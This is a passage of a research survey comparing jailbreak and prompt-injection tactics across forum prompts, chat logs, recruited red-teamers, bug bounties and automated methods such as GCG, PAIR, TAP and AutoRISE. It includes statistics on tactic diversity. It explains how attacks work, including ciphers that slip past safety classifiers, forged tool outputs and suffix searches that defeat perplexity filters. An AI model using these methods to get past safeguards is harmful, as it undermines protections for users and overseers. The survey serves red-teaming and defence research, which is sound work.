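Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. But participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. 12.8% of the submitted attacks succeeded. As on Crucible, a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

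The contest's rules gave participants some advantages over a real attacker. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they could insert text only once, so they couldn't adjust it to the agent's replies within a conversation.

Mia and colleagues list 27 strategies from the submissions. Some are familiar from shared jailbreaks, such as fictional settings, new personas, claimed authority and fake system messages. Others depend on the agent's use of tools, such as forging a tool's output or inventing an error and a procedure for fixing it. Someone typing into an ordinary chatbot has little use for these, so their absence from chat logs isn't surprising.

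Such contests now take place regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of this one between late 2025 and August 2026. As organizers put more of their prize money into attacks on agents, more of the newest human attacks will be prompt injections, which can't be compared directly with the jailbreaks people shared in 2023.

### What the Scale AI red-teamers wrote

Li and colleagues published a list of tactics that Scale AI's red-teamers had developed over dozens of commercial projects. It has seven main types:

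| Tactic | What the red-teamer does |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks plainly for the harmful content |
| Echoing | Has the model repeat, confirm or expand a harmful statement |
| Hidden intention streamline | Asks a series of harmless-looking questions that add up to a harmful request |
| Injection | Supplies particular words, instructions or permissions to shape the answer |
| Obfuscation | Hides the request among other material, or behind synonyms, codes or another language |
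| Output format | Asks for a certain format or style, such as an email or a debate |
| Request framing | Presents the request as fictional, urgent, emotional or part of a program |

The list divides attacks differently from the seven families used by Giarrusso and colleagues. Role-play, which is central to the forum prompts, is one of many subtypes of request framing. Gradual questioning, which is nearly absent from collections of single prompts, has its own category. Red-teamers chose one main tactic for each attack, even if they had combined several.

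Obfuscation, hidden intention and direct requests worked against all four defenses. A direct request uses no tactic, so in some of the human "jailbreaks" the model simply answered the question. Li and colleagues didn't report how often the defended models would have answered each of the 240 requests if asked directly, which would have shown how much the tactics added.

The red-teamers' comments suggest that they chose tactics to suit the defense. RR tended to produce gibberish when certain words came up, so several people gave the forbidden concepts new names. One person relied heavily on telling DERTA that everything meant its opposite, but found LAT almost immune to this. Several people found fiction, usually a favorite tactic, less effective than normal against these defenses. Another red-teamer had a chatbot write a fake scholarly article and used it to persuade CYGNET that something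 harmful was harmless. One asked about subjects such as sheep in New Zealand between attempts, without knowing whether this helped.

If the same people had attacked an ordinary chatbot, they would probably have used more fiction and fewer invented words. How often a tactic appears in this dataset therefore depends partly on which defenses Scale AI chose to test.

The public dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, is also incomplete. It contains 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, although red-teamers had about 685 successes on HarmBench requests alone. On legal advice, Li and colleagues left out many attacks involving biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and removed all the model's replies. If red-teamers used different tactics for those subjects, anyone who studies only the public data will miss them.

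### Students and fiction

The students in Giarrusso and colleagues' exercise had less experience and an easier target, the small model Minerva-7B. Some of their nine tasks were to get the model to produce harmful or biased content, while others resembled Crucible's puzzles, such as making the model reveal a secret word. They produced 1,364 dialogues, and 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

Most dialogues combined several tactics, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. "Ready-made triggers" are strings that earlier researchers found automatically and that the students were allowed to paste in.

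| Family | Share of dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Ready-made triggers | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| No tactic | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Impersonation and fiction was the most common family, as it was in the forum collections. The students may have thought of it because it is easy, or because they already knew DAN and similar prompts. The exercise can't distinguish between these explanations.

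Encoding had the lowest success rate of the seven families, but the differences are small. It worked in 13 of 139 dialogues, compared with 11 of 100 for privilege escalation and 7 of 110 with no tactic. The tasks also varied in difficulty. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time on a task that involved breaking an arbitrary rule in the model's instructions, so a family that students used often on that task would look more effective than it was.

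The ready-made triggers worked most often, in 12 of 51 dialogues. Students chose where to use these strings, but an algorithm had written them, so a dataset that labeled everything from this exercise as "human" would mislabel some of its most successful attacks.

### Ciphers from bug bounties

Encoding did poorly in the classroom, but it dominates a recent collection of expert attacks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 28 attacks to test how well Anthropic's Claude models still answer difficult questions while jailbroken. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and five from expert red-teaming organizations, which Zhu and colleagues identify as British and US government institutes. The other eight were already public, including one posted on X by a well-known jailbreaker called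 Pliny.

Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers, including 11 of the 15 from the bounty program. The simple ones replace letters with similar-looking numbers or with Morse code. More elaborate ones turn the request into chess openings or hide it in sequences of numbers, and some also tell the model to encode its answer.

One likely reason for the difference is that the targets had different defenses. Minerva had no separate filter in the students' exercise, so an attack only had to persuade the model. Anthropic protects its stronger models with classifiers that read the conversation and block harmful content. A cipher can hide the request from the classifiers, as long as the model can still read it.

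The success of an encoded attack also depends on whether the model can decode the cipher. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Minerva, a much weaker model, probably couldn't decode many of the students' requests. The same encoded attacks may therefore become more effective as models improve.

The bounty's rules also favor ciphers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which red-teamers received eight harmful questions and had to find a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works on all of them. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least half as well as an answer from a model without safeguards. A cipher is easy to reuse across questions because it can encode any text, whereas a conversation that slowly approaches one forbidden subject usually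 needs rewriting for the next.

Zhu and colleagues narrowed the selection further, to attacks they could apply by putting a question into a template, encoding it if necessary, without a language model to adapt it. This made it practical to test the same attacks on thousands of questions but leaves little room for the gradual conversations that Scale AI's red-teamers relied on. The 19 ciphers are therefore not evidence that experts have stopped using conversational attacks.

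These results also don't show that ciphers still work. Zhu and colleagues report that most of the 28 attacks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests, some complicated ciphers evaded the latest classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the models' ability to answer correctly by about a third. The only attack that evaded it reliably with almost no such loss used text that an algorithm had found.

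## Attacks generated by automated methods

In an automated attack, a program searches for a prompt that works by producing one, measuring how close it came to working, changing something and trying again. Methods differ mainly in what they change: the tokens after a request, the wording of a whole prompt, a template that a person wrote, or the attack program itself. That choice largely determines what the finished prompts look like and how much of them comes from people.

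### Suffixes that no person would write

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known white-box attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the request unchanged and searches for a string of tokens to add after it that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, since a model that has started to agree will probably carry on. For the question about the detective novel, the target opening might be "Sure, here is who the murderer is".

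GCG tries to lower a number called the loss:

L(x) = −log p(y* | x).

Here x is the request with its suffix, y* is the target opening, and p is the probability that the model assigns to that opening. The loss falls from about 13.8 when this probability is one in a million to about 0.7 when it is one in two. At each step, GCG shortlists replacement tokens for the suffix using the model's gradients, which estimate how small changes in the input would affect the loss. It then tests some of these replacements and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

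The formula doesn't favor readable text, so the suffixes usually look like gibberish. It doesn't measure harm either. Zou and colleagues point out that if the target were only the word "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke, so they made the target opening repeat the request.

The attack got Vicuna to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviors. Zou and colleagues also searched for suffixes that worked on many requests and several open models at once, then tried them on commercial models whose internals they couldn't see. The success rate reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

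Forum users didn't write these suffixes, but the goal of making the model's first sentence an agreement came from people. Zou and colleagues credit those who jailbroke models by hand and told them to start with "sure", an instruction that worked only marginally.

### Rewriting a prompt after each refusal

An attacker doesn't need access to the target model's internals if another language model can write the prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). After each failure, the attacking model is given its own prompt, the target's answer and a judge's score, and writes a new prompt. The target isn't given the earlier prompts, so the finished attack has a single turn.

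By default, PAIR runs 30 of these sequences in parallel, with up to three prompts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. It succeeded most often on the first or second prompt of a sequence, so its success probably depends more on making many fresh starts than on revising prompts after refusals. On Vicuna, PAIR needed an average of 10 queries per success, compared with about 256,000 for GCG.

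Chao and colleagues gave PAIR's attacking model three versions of its instructions, based on logical appeal, authority endorsement and role-play, each with examples and explanations of why they might work. The role-play version alone found 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks for Vicuna, which is good evidence that role-play worked better on that model than the other two tactics. When the team removed the examples, the success rate fell from 93% to 76%, and the prompts became more direct and less creative. Because the instructions already described role-play, PAIR's output isn't evidence that a program discovered it independently of the people who post on forums.

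Chao and colleagues also tested the ten most successful templates from JailbreakChat. Llama Guard, the safety classifier, judged the replies.

| Target | PAIR | Average of ten JailbreakChat templates |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% |

They warn that picking the ten best templates makes the human-written prompts look more effective. The counting method favors PAIR, however, because PAIR gets up to 90 tries at a request, while the figure for the templates is the average of their individual success rates. On GPT-3.5, ten templates that each work on 20% of requests could together cover anywhere from 20% to 100% of them. PAIR's lead on GPT-4 is more secure, because all ten templates together would have covered only about 30% of requests even if no two had worked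 on the same one.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which writes several variations of a prompt at each step (branching) and discards the unpromising ones before querying the target model. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Branching accounted for most of the higher success rate, while pruning mainly reduced the number of queries. Without branching, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

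Mehrotra and colleagues say that TAP needs no existing jailbreaks as input. Users don't have to supply any, but the attacking model's instructions contain examples of variations and reasons why they might work. Even without such examples, an attacking model was probably trained on jailbreaks that people posted online, since its training data includes text from the web.

### Persuasion techniques from social science

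*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) draws on research about how people persuade one another. It lists 40 techniques under 13 strategies, including evidence, expert endorsement, flattery, appeals to emotion, time pressure and threats. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 100 to 230 examples to rewrite a plain request using a specified technique. They call the rewritten requests persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP).

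In their main test, the PAP researchers collected rewrites that had already worked, trained a second rewriting model on them, and tried different techniques in turn. PAP succeeded on more than 92% of requests within ten trials on Llama-2-7B-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. PAIR succeeded on 4% on the same Llama model, but the two teams used different judges and different rules for repeated tries, so the size of the gap means little.

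PAP depends less on forum prompts than most readable attacks do. Zeng and colleagues cite a Reddit post, the "grandma exploit", as an emotional appeal that had already worked, but they drew their list of persuasion techniques from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. If the same techniques turn up in chat logs, people may be using ordinary persuasion on chatbots without copying it from anyone.

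PAP's list of 40 techniques also influenced PAIR. The 2024 revision of PAIR's paper credits Zeng and colleagues for its three kinds of instruction: logical appeal, authority endorsement and role-play. The first two are on PAP's list, but role-play isn't. Zeng and colleagues treat it as part of the older approach that they wanted to move beyond. PAIR's most productive instructions used role-play, which is also the tactic most typical of shared prompts.

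### Mutating prompts that people wrote

Some methods start from a jailbreak written by a person. The genetic algorithm in *AutoDAN* (2023) begins with a prototype jailbreak prompt, and a language model writes variants of it. The algorithm scores the variants, keeps the best, swaps pieces between them and alters their wording. It stops when the target model's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, which is the weakest of the usual standards of success.

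*GPTFUZZER* (2023) adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. It mutates human-written templates into new ones. According to the paper, the method works even when the starting templates vary in quality, which matters because many shared prompts no longer work as posted.

| Method | What the search changes | What people supplied | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
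| GCG | A suffix after the request | The aim of an agreeing first sentence | Gibberish after a plain request |
| PAIR | The whole prompt | Three tactics, with examples | Readable text, mostly role-play |
| TAP | The whole prompt, in several branches | Examples of variations | Readable text |
| PAP | The way the request is argued | 40 persuasion techniques | A readable, persuasive request |
| AutoDAN | A complete jailbreak prompt | A human-written jailbreak | Close variants of the original |
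| GPTFuzzer | A template | Human-written templates | New templates |

A dataset that labels all of these prompts "automated" mixes text that only an algorithm would produce, such as GCG's suffixes, with edited copies of forum prompts, such as AutoDAN's. If AutoDAN's prompts resemble forum prompts, it is because they are derived from them, but the same resemblance in GCG's suffixes would be surprising.

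### Combining tactics from chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* turned tactics mined from chat logs into new attacks. For each seed request, it picked a few tactics at random and had a language model, such as Mixtral, rewrite the request using them. For example, the tactics "use humor" and "claim that a job requires it" might turn a request into a plea from a comedy writer with a deadline. Two classifiers then removed rewrites that had gone off topic or become harmless.

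By default, the team kept one tactic fixed, the "seed leading sentence". Its name suggests that it is similar to GCG's agreeing first sentence. When the team let this tactic vary like the others, the success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 95.1% to 92.7%.

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know many ways of breaking it, so the team also measured how many different successful attacks each method found. It counted two attacks as distinct if the similarity of their embeddings was below 0.75. Let ASR@i be the share of requests for which a method finds at least i distinct successful attacks within 30 tries. The diversity measure is the average for i from 1 to 5:

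(ASR@1 + ASR@2 + ASR@3 + ASR@4 + ASR@5) / 5.

A method that finds exactly one distinct successful attack for each request scores 20%, and a method that finds at least five for each request scores 100%.

The test used 159 requests from HarmBench. These are the results on Vicuna-7B:

| Method | Requests broken at least once | Diversity measure | Tactic clusters in successful attacks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
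| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 55 | 8.65 |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 27 | 9.42 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | 36 | 13.74 |
| GCG | 89.9% | Not measured | Not measured | 4,062.57 |

WildTeaming and PAIR succeeded on about the same number of requests, but WildTeaming found many more distinct attacks. On GPT-4, WildTeaming had a success rate of 79.9% and a diversity score of 60.1%, compared with 78.6% and 44.9% for PAIR. The diversity gap was smallest on GPT-3.5, at 4.6 percentage points.

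The measure suits WildTeaming's design because each new attempt starts with newly drawn tactics. The measure also compares the meaning of whole texts, so two prompts with the same tactic but different stories can count as distinct. The number of tactic clusters better indicates how many attack methods each program used. WildTeaming also leads on this count, with about twice as many clusters as PAIR on Vicuna.

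AutoDAN's successful prompts were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.97, yet they contained more tactic clusters than PAIR's. This is probably because AutoDAN starts from a human-written jailbreak that already combines many tactics and keeps most of it. Its cluster count therefore reflects the original prompt more than the search.

### Attacks that have to look natural

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, it is

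exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p for each token),

where p is the probability the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. WildTeaming's attacks scored close to 8 or 9 on every target. GCG's scored between about 2,300 and 4,300.

A filter can easily catch text this surprising. Chao and colleagues tested one that blocks any prompt with a higher perplexity than the most surprising plain request in their benchmark. It cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. However, they generated both sets of attacks without the filter. An attacker who knows about a filter can search for a suffix that passes it.

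In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) measured how natural prompts were with an n-gram model, which estimates how likely a short run of words is from how often it occurs in a large collection of text, in this case a trillion tokens. The measure therefore doesn't depend on any one chatbot's estimates of how likely text is. They then adapted several attacks so that each had to find prompts within the same limit on this measure.

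Token-search attacks such as GCG significantly outperformed attacks written by a language model, such as those from PAIR. Overall, success rates against modern safety-tuned models were lower than earlier studies had reported.

Token search had an advantage over prompts written by a language model, even though those prompts are readable and therefore harder to filter. The target model still has to comply with them, and PAIR, which generates such prompts, had already done badly against models with strong safety training.

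*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an earlier workshop version, reported in its abstract that even the best adapted attacks struggled to exceed a 40% success rate on safety-tuned models. The later abstract keeps the general conclusion but omits the figure, so 40% isn't a reliable ceiling.

An n-gram model scores only short runs of words, so a suffix made of common phrases could stay within the limit even if the whole suffix made no sense. A prompt could therefore count as "natural-looking" in this test without being something a person would have written.

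### Searching for strategies instead of prompts

Newer systems search for entire attack strategies. An early example is AutoDAN-Turbo, which *ForgeDAN* (2025) describes as exploring and recombining jailbreak strategies over many sessions. By 2026, several teams had assigned this search to coding agents, which can rewrite the attack program itself.

In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), an agent edits a single program, runs it against the targets, reads the results and keeps the change if the score rose. In *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent maintains a library of "skills", which are written procedures for rewriting a request. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns published attacks into runnable code that an agent can revise and combine. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes a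 simpler approach, replacing WildTeaming's random draws with a small neural network that learns which combinations of request and tactics tend to work.

| System | What it starts from | What earns a reward or a place in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming's data | An evaluator's verdict that an attack worked |
| AutoRISE | Nine techniques, including DAN-style prompts | A score based 60% on success and 40% on variety and coverage |
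| JailbreakSkill | 16 skills from papers, code repositories and the web | Breaking at least one request that earlier skills hadn't |
| RedDarwin | 47 published attacks | A higher success rate than the attacks it came from |

All four methods started from what people had already found and got much better results from it. Over 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B, random combinations of WildTeaming's tactics succeeded 8.8% of the time. The more aggressive version of the system by Zymet and colleagues reached 45.0% with the same pool of tactics. This suggests that a low success rate for attacks built from users' tactics may be due as much to poor selection as to weak tactics.

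RedDarwin's revisions improved 44 of the 47 original attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. One attack that replaced words with emojis went from 0.5% to 60.5% after the agent added a legend and a story. Some of the improvement could be luck, because the agent chose which revisions to keep using the same requests and models that produced these success rates. But luck is unlikely to explain most of it, since a selection of the best evolved attacks averaged 76.3% on new requests, compared with 38.5% for the best originals.

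With the whole collection available and ten queries per request, a coding agent succeeded on all 50 test requests against GPT-5.6 Sol and 92% against Claude Sonnet 5. The older attacks still helped. In a small test of 20 requests on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the original 47 attacks raised the agent's success rate from 25% to 50%, and adding the evolved ones raised it to 75%.

### Whether the new systems found new tactics

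AutoRISE is the only one of the four with an explicit reward for novelty. Its score is

S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm categories covered + target models broken).

Novelty is the share of prompts that aren't too similar to any prompt from the previous three rounds. An attack can therefore count as novel even if forum users have shared it for years, as long as the program hasn't recently produced anything too similar.

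In a test on GPT-4.1, Gautam and colleagues compared agents with three levels of freedom. Late in the run, an agent that could change only numerical settings had an average success rate of 46%. One that could also add new templates reached 64%, and one that could rewrite the whole program reached 79%. The last agent wrote eight new kinds of prompt, which presented requests as, for example, an academic peer review, a regulatory inquiry or sworn testimony. The team reports that each combined two or more of the starting techniques. These prompts belong with fictional scenarios and claimed authority, though their wording looks new.

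When the team ran AutoRISE against four moderately protected models, the agent needed few new techniques. Role-play, hypothetical framing and misleading examples accounted for 90% of its jailbreaks. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time, and the agent switched to two others. One teaches the target a made-up substitution cipher, and the other fills the conversation with harmless questions and answers before the real request. Together they produced 97% of the jailbreaks in that run.

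Gautam and colleagues call invented ciphers and attacks with many examples "structural inventions", but other researchers had described both by 2024. Ma and colleagues cite a paper from that year on the ciphers, and Wen and colleagues cite one on the attacks with many examples. AutoRISE's nine starting techniques also included encoding and misleading examples, and the agent's instructions listed more attack techniques and gave hints for well-protected models. The run does show that a stronger defense pushed the agent from role-play toward ciphers. Human experts made a similar choice against Anthropic's classifiers.

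JailbreakSkill's main claim to novelty is a skill that presents the request as an unfinished document for the model to complete. The skill contributed to a 17.5-point rise in the system's success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, after the agent began developing its own skills. But Liu and colleagues had already listed text continuation as a form of attention shifting in their 2023 study of JailbreakChat prompts, and JailbreakSkill's starting library already included skills for completing code and filling in tables.

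The system also has a lenient rule for accepting skills. It keeps a new skill in the library if that skill works on a single request where the earlier ones had failed. Since chatbots' replies vary, another attempt with an old skill might sometimes have worked too.

RedDarwin has the most open-ended search of the four. Its agent proposed ten attacks without starting from a particular parent, and these averaged 83.2% on the development models. The agent could see the existing collection and the record of earlier failures, so these attacks aren't independent of the 47 originals. Ma and colleagues analyze how the attacks' mechanisms combine, but they don't show that any of the ten belongs to a new tactic family. The system by Zymet and colleagues can't be used to test whether automated search finds new families, because it only selects from tactics that WildTeaming had already listed.

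## Which tactics appear in only one source

Most jailbreak studies use their own categories, so it is hard to tell whether two collections contain different tactics or the same tactics under different labels. *WildTeaming at Scale* reduced this problem by applying one procedure to several sources. GPT-4 described the tactics in every prompt, as it did for the chat logs, and software clustered the descriptions by meaning.

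| Source | Prompts | Tactic descriptions | Clusters | Clusters per prompt | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 8,981 | 62,218 | 3,903 | 0.43 | 6.93 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 43,220 | 2,526 | 0.32 | 5.49 |
| Both logs together | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 0.34 | 6.26 |
| Shared prompts | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 0.77 | 6.57 |
| PAIR | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 0.41 | 4.64 |
| TAP | 398 | 1,861 | 149 | 0.37 | 4.68 |
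| PAP | 398 | 1,564 | 118 | 0.30 | 3.93 |

The shared prompts are jailbreaks from the Shen collection, and the last three rows are automated attacks. The team published every column except clusters per prompt, which is the number of clusters divided by the number of prompts.

### Comparing collections of different sizes

WildTeaming concludes that chat logs contain the richest set of tactics. WildChat has almost eight times as many clusters as the shared prompts, but it also has more than 13 times as many prompts.

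Shared prompts have the most clusters per prompt, at 0.77, but this ratio favors small collections. It falls as a collection grows because later prompts increasingly repeat tactics from earlier ones.

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they compare the number of species in two forests after catching more insects in one of them. A common solution is rarefaction, which estimates how many species each collection would contain if it were cut down to the same size. Suppose a collection has N prompts, and cluster i appears in f_i of them. The expected number of clusters in a random sample of n prompts is

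S(n) = Σ [1 − C(N − f_i, n) / C(N, n)],

where the sum runs over all clusters and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the sample misses cluster i entirely.

Suppose a hypothetical collection of ten prompts contains 12 clusters, four that appear in three prompts each and eight that appear in only one. Five prompts chosen at random have a 92% chance of including each common cluster and a 50% chance of including each rare one, so they contain 7.7 clusters on average. That is about 1.5 clusters per prompt, compared with 1.2 in the full collection, even though the prompts come from the same collection.

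The exact calculation requires the number of prompts in which each cluster appears, and the team's table gives only totals. But the totals are enough to set a lower limit. Every cluster appears in at least one prompt, so a random sample of n prompts from a collection of N has at least an n/N chance of containing it. Random samples of 400 prompts, the size of the PAIR collection, would therefore contain an average of at least 306 clusters for the shared prompts and at least 174 for WildChat, compared with 162 in PAIR.

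The shared prompts and WildChat are therefore more varied than PAIR's attacks, at least as GPT-4 described them. The real gaps are probably much larger, because the lower limits assume that each cluster appears in only one prompt, while the average WildChat cluster contains 16 descriptions.

This method can't show whether the logs or the shared prompts are more varied. In a sample of 666 prompts, WildChat would have at least 289 clusters, but it could have more than the shared prompts' 510. In a sample of 400, LMSYS-Chat-1M would have at least 128 clusters, a minimum too low to show whether it is more varied than PAIR.

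The limits also assume that the clusters stay the same when a collection shrinks, but software that groups texts by similarity may group a smaller set somewhat differently. This could affect WildChat's minimum lead over PAIR, which is only 12 clusters, but it is unlikely to eliminate the shared prompts' lead.

The three automated methods have samples of almost the same size, so their cluster counts need no correction. PAP has the fewest clusters, even though it uses a list of 40 persuasion techniques. One likely reason is that its techniques all concern how to argue for a request, while PAIR can also change the setting, the speaker and the form of the answer.

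### How many tactics a prompt combines

The average number of tactics per prompt doesn't depend on the size of the collection, since a random half should have about the same average as the whole. The average is 6.9 for WildChat, 6.6 for the shared prompts and 4.6 for PAIR. WildTeaming takes the higher figures for logs as a sign that users' attacks are more adversarial than automated ones.

The average number of tactics per prompt doesn't distinguish logs from shared prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M averages 5.5, and the gap between it and WildChat, the other log, is about four times the gap between WildChat and the shared prompts.

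Some of the difference between users and programs may come from the procedure. The team told GPT-4 to list every tactic, so a long prompt gives it more to report. GPT-4 also found about two tactics per prompt in three public safety-training datasets that the team considered not adversarial enough, so every average probably includes some tactics that GPT-4 would list even for weakly adversarial prompts. From the logs, the team kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a lightly trained model, which removed many plain requests and probably raised the average.

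That last explanation doesn't apply to the shared prompts, which still average two more tactics than PAIR's attacks. So people who write jailbreaks for others to copy probably do use more tactics than PAIR does. The number of tactics doesn't measure how well a prompt works, though, and some may be left over from earlier versions.

### How much two chat logs overlap

WildTeaming doesn't report how many clusters its two logs share, but the totals suggest that they share 741. The logs have 3,903 and 2,526 clusters, which add up to 6,429, but the combined total is 5,688. The shared clusters would be 13% of that total, and the other 87% seem to be in only one log.

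WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are very similar sources, since both contain conversations people had with free chatbots on research websites. If most clusters at this level of detail appear in only one of these two logs, then a cluster's absence from the shared prompts or from PAIR's attacks is weak evidence that forum users or programs don't use the tactic.

The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many clusters both logs missed. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and make another catch. If a tenth of the new catch carries marks, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of the population. The estimate is

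total = (first catch × second catch) / fish caught both times.

For the logs, this gives 3,903 × 2,526 / 741, or about 13,300 clusters. Neither log would contain about 7,600 of them.

The estimate depends on several assumptions, and the logs probably violate all of them.

| Assumption | How the logs may violate it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs draw on the same set of tactics | The websites offered different models and attracted different users | Too high |
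| Finding a tactic in one log doesn't make it more likely in the other | Users pasted the same shared prompts into both, and GPT-4 had the same list of 35 seed tactics for both | Too low |
| Every tactic is equally easy to find | Role-play is very common, while other tactics may appear once | Too low |
| Each cluster is one tactic | Different wordings of one tactic form separate clusters | Too high |
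| Matching clusters are the same tactic | Software puts different tactics into one cluster | Too low |

The team also doesn't specify whether it produced the combined figure by clustering the two logs again as one set. If it did, 741 isn't strictly a count of shared clusters, because a description from LMSYS-Chat-1M could have joined two WildChat clusters that were separate before. That would lower the combined total and make the overlap look larger.

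An error of this kind that changed the combined total by 100, or less than 2%, would change the estimate by 12% to 16%. If joining clusters had lowered the total by 100, the real overlap would be 641 and the estimate would rise to about 15,400. If splitting clusters had raised it by 100, the overlap would be 841 and the estimate would fall to about 11,700.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, in tests where the true total was known. In one environment, the 95% intervals contained the true total 95% of the time when the records had exact identifiers, but 40% of the time when Theodoro matched records by what the actions did. Nothing in the output revealed the failure. Matching tactics by the meaning of their descriptions carries a similar risk.

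A better calculation would use the prompts themselves. *STADS* (2018), which applies ecological statistics to software testing, describes the Chao2 estimator. It gives a lower bound on the number of species when one sample can contain several, as a prompt can contain several tactics. For a large collection, the bound is approximately

clusters found + a² / 2b,

where a is the number of clusters found in exactly one prompt and b is the number found in exactly two. The published totals include neither number.

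A developer may find the total number of tactics less useful than the number of new ones that another search of a given length would find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) makes this distinction for species. The two logs give a partial estimate of the second number. After 8,981 WildChat prompts, 7,873 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M added 1,785 clusters, or one for every 4.4 prompts. Even if many of those clusters are only new wordings, the search was still far from finding every cluster.

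### Tactic families by source

Tactic families are broad, so the absence of a whole family from one source means more than the absence of a single tactic. The comparison below uses the seven families from Giarrusso and colleagues, with a few changes. It separates code words from ciphers, because people use them very differently, and adds a row for strings that a search program found. It also replaces "data poisoning" with its best-documented form, gradual steering, in which each message moves the conversation slightly closer to the forbidden answer.

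The evidence for gradual steering by a program comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which tested 600 pairings of attacking and target models. The study used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, an automated attack that works over several turns.

In the table, a tactic is "common" if it appeared in at least a tenth of a study's attacks or the study listed it among the main tactics, "rare" if it appeared less often, and "present" if the study recorded it without a useful count.

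| Tactic | Shared prompts | Chat logs | Recruited red-teamers | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | Common: Liu and colleagues | Common: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Common: Giarrusso and colleagues | Common: Chao and colleagues |
| Claims of a special mode | Common: Liu and colleagues | Present: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Rare: Giarrusso and colleagues | Present: *WildTeaming at Scale* |
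| Conflicting instructions, such as orders not to refuse | Common: Shen and colleagues | Present: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Common: Giarrusso and colleagues | Common: *WildTeaming at Scale* |
| Persuasion and threats | Rare: Liu and colleagues | Present: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Common: Giarrusso and colleagues | Common: Zeng and colleagues |
| Distraction and nested tasks | Rare: Liu and colleagues | Present: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Common: Giarrusso and colleagues | Present: Wen and colleagues |
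| Code words | Not found: Shen and colleagues | Common: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Present: Li and colleagues | Present: Panfilov and colleagues |
| Ciphers | Not found: Shen and colleagues | Not found: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Common: Zhu and colleagues | Common: Gautam and colleagues |
| Gradual steering | Not looked for: Shen and colleagues | Not looked for: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Common: Li and colleagues | Present: Panfilov and colleagues |
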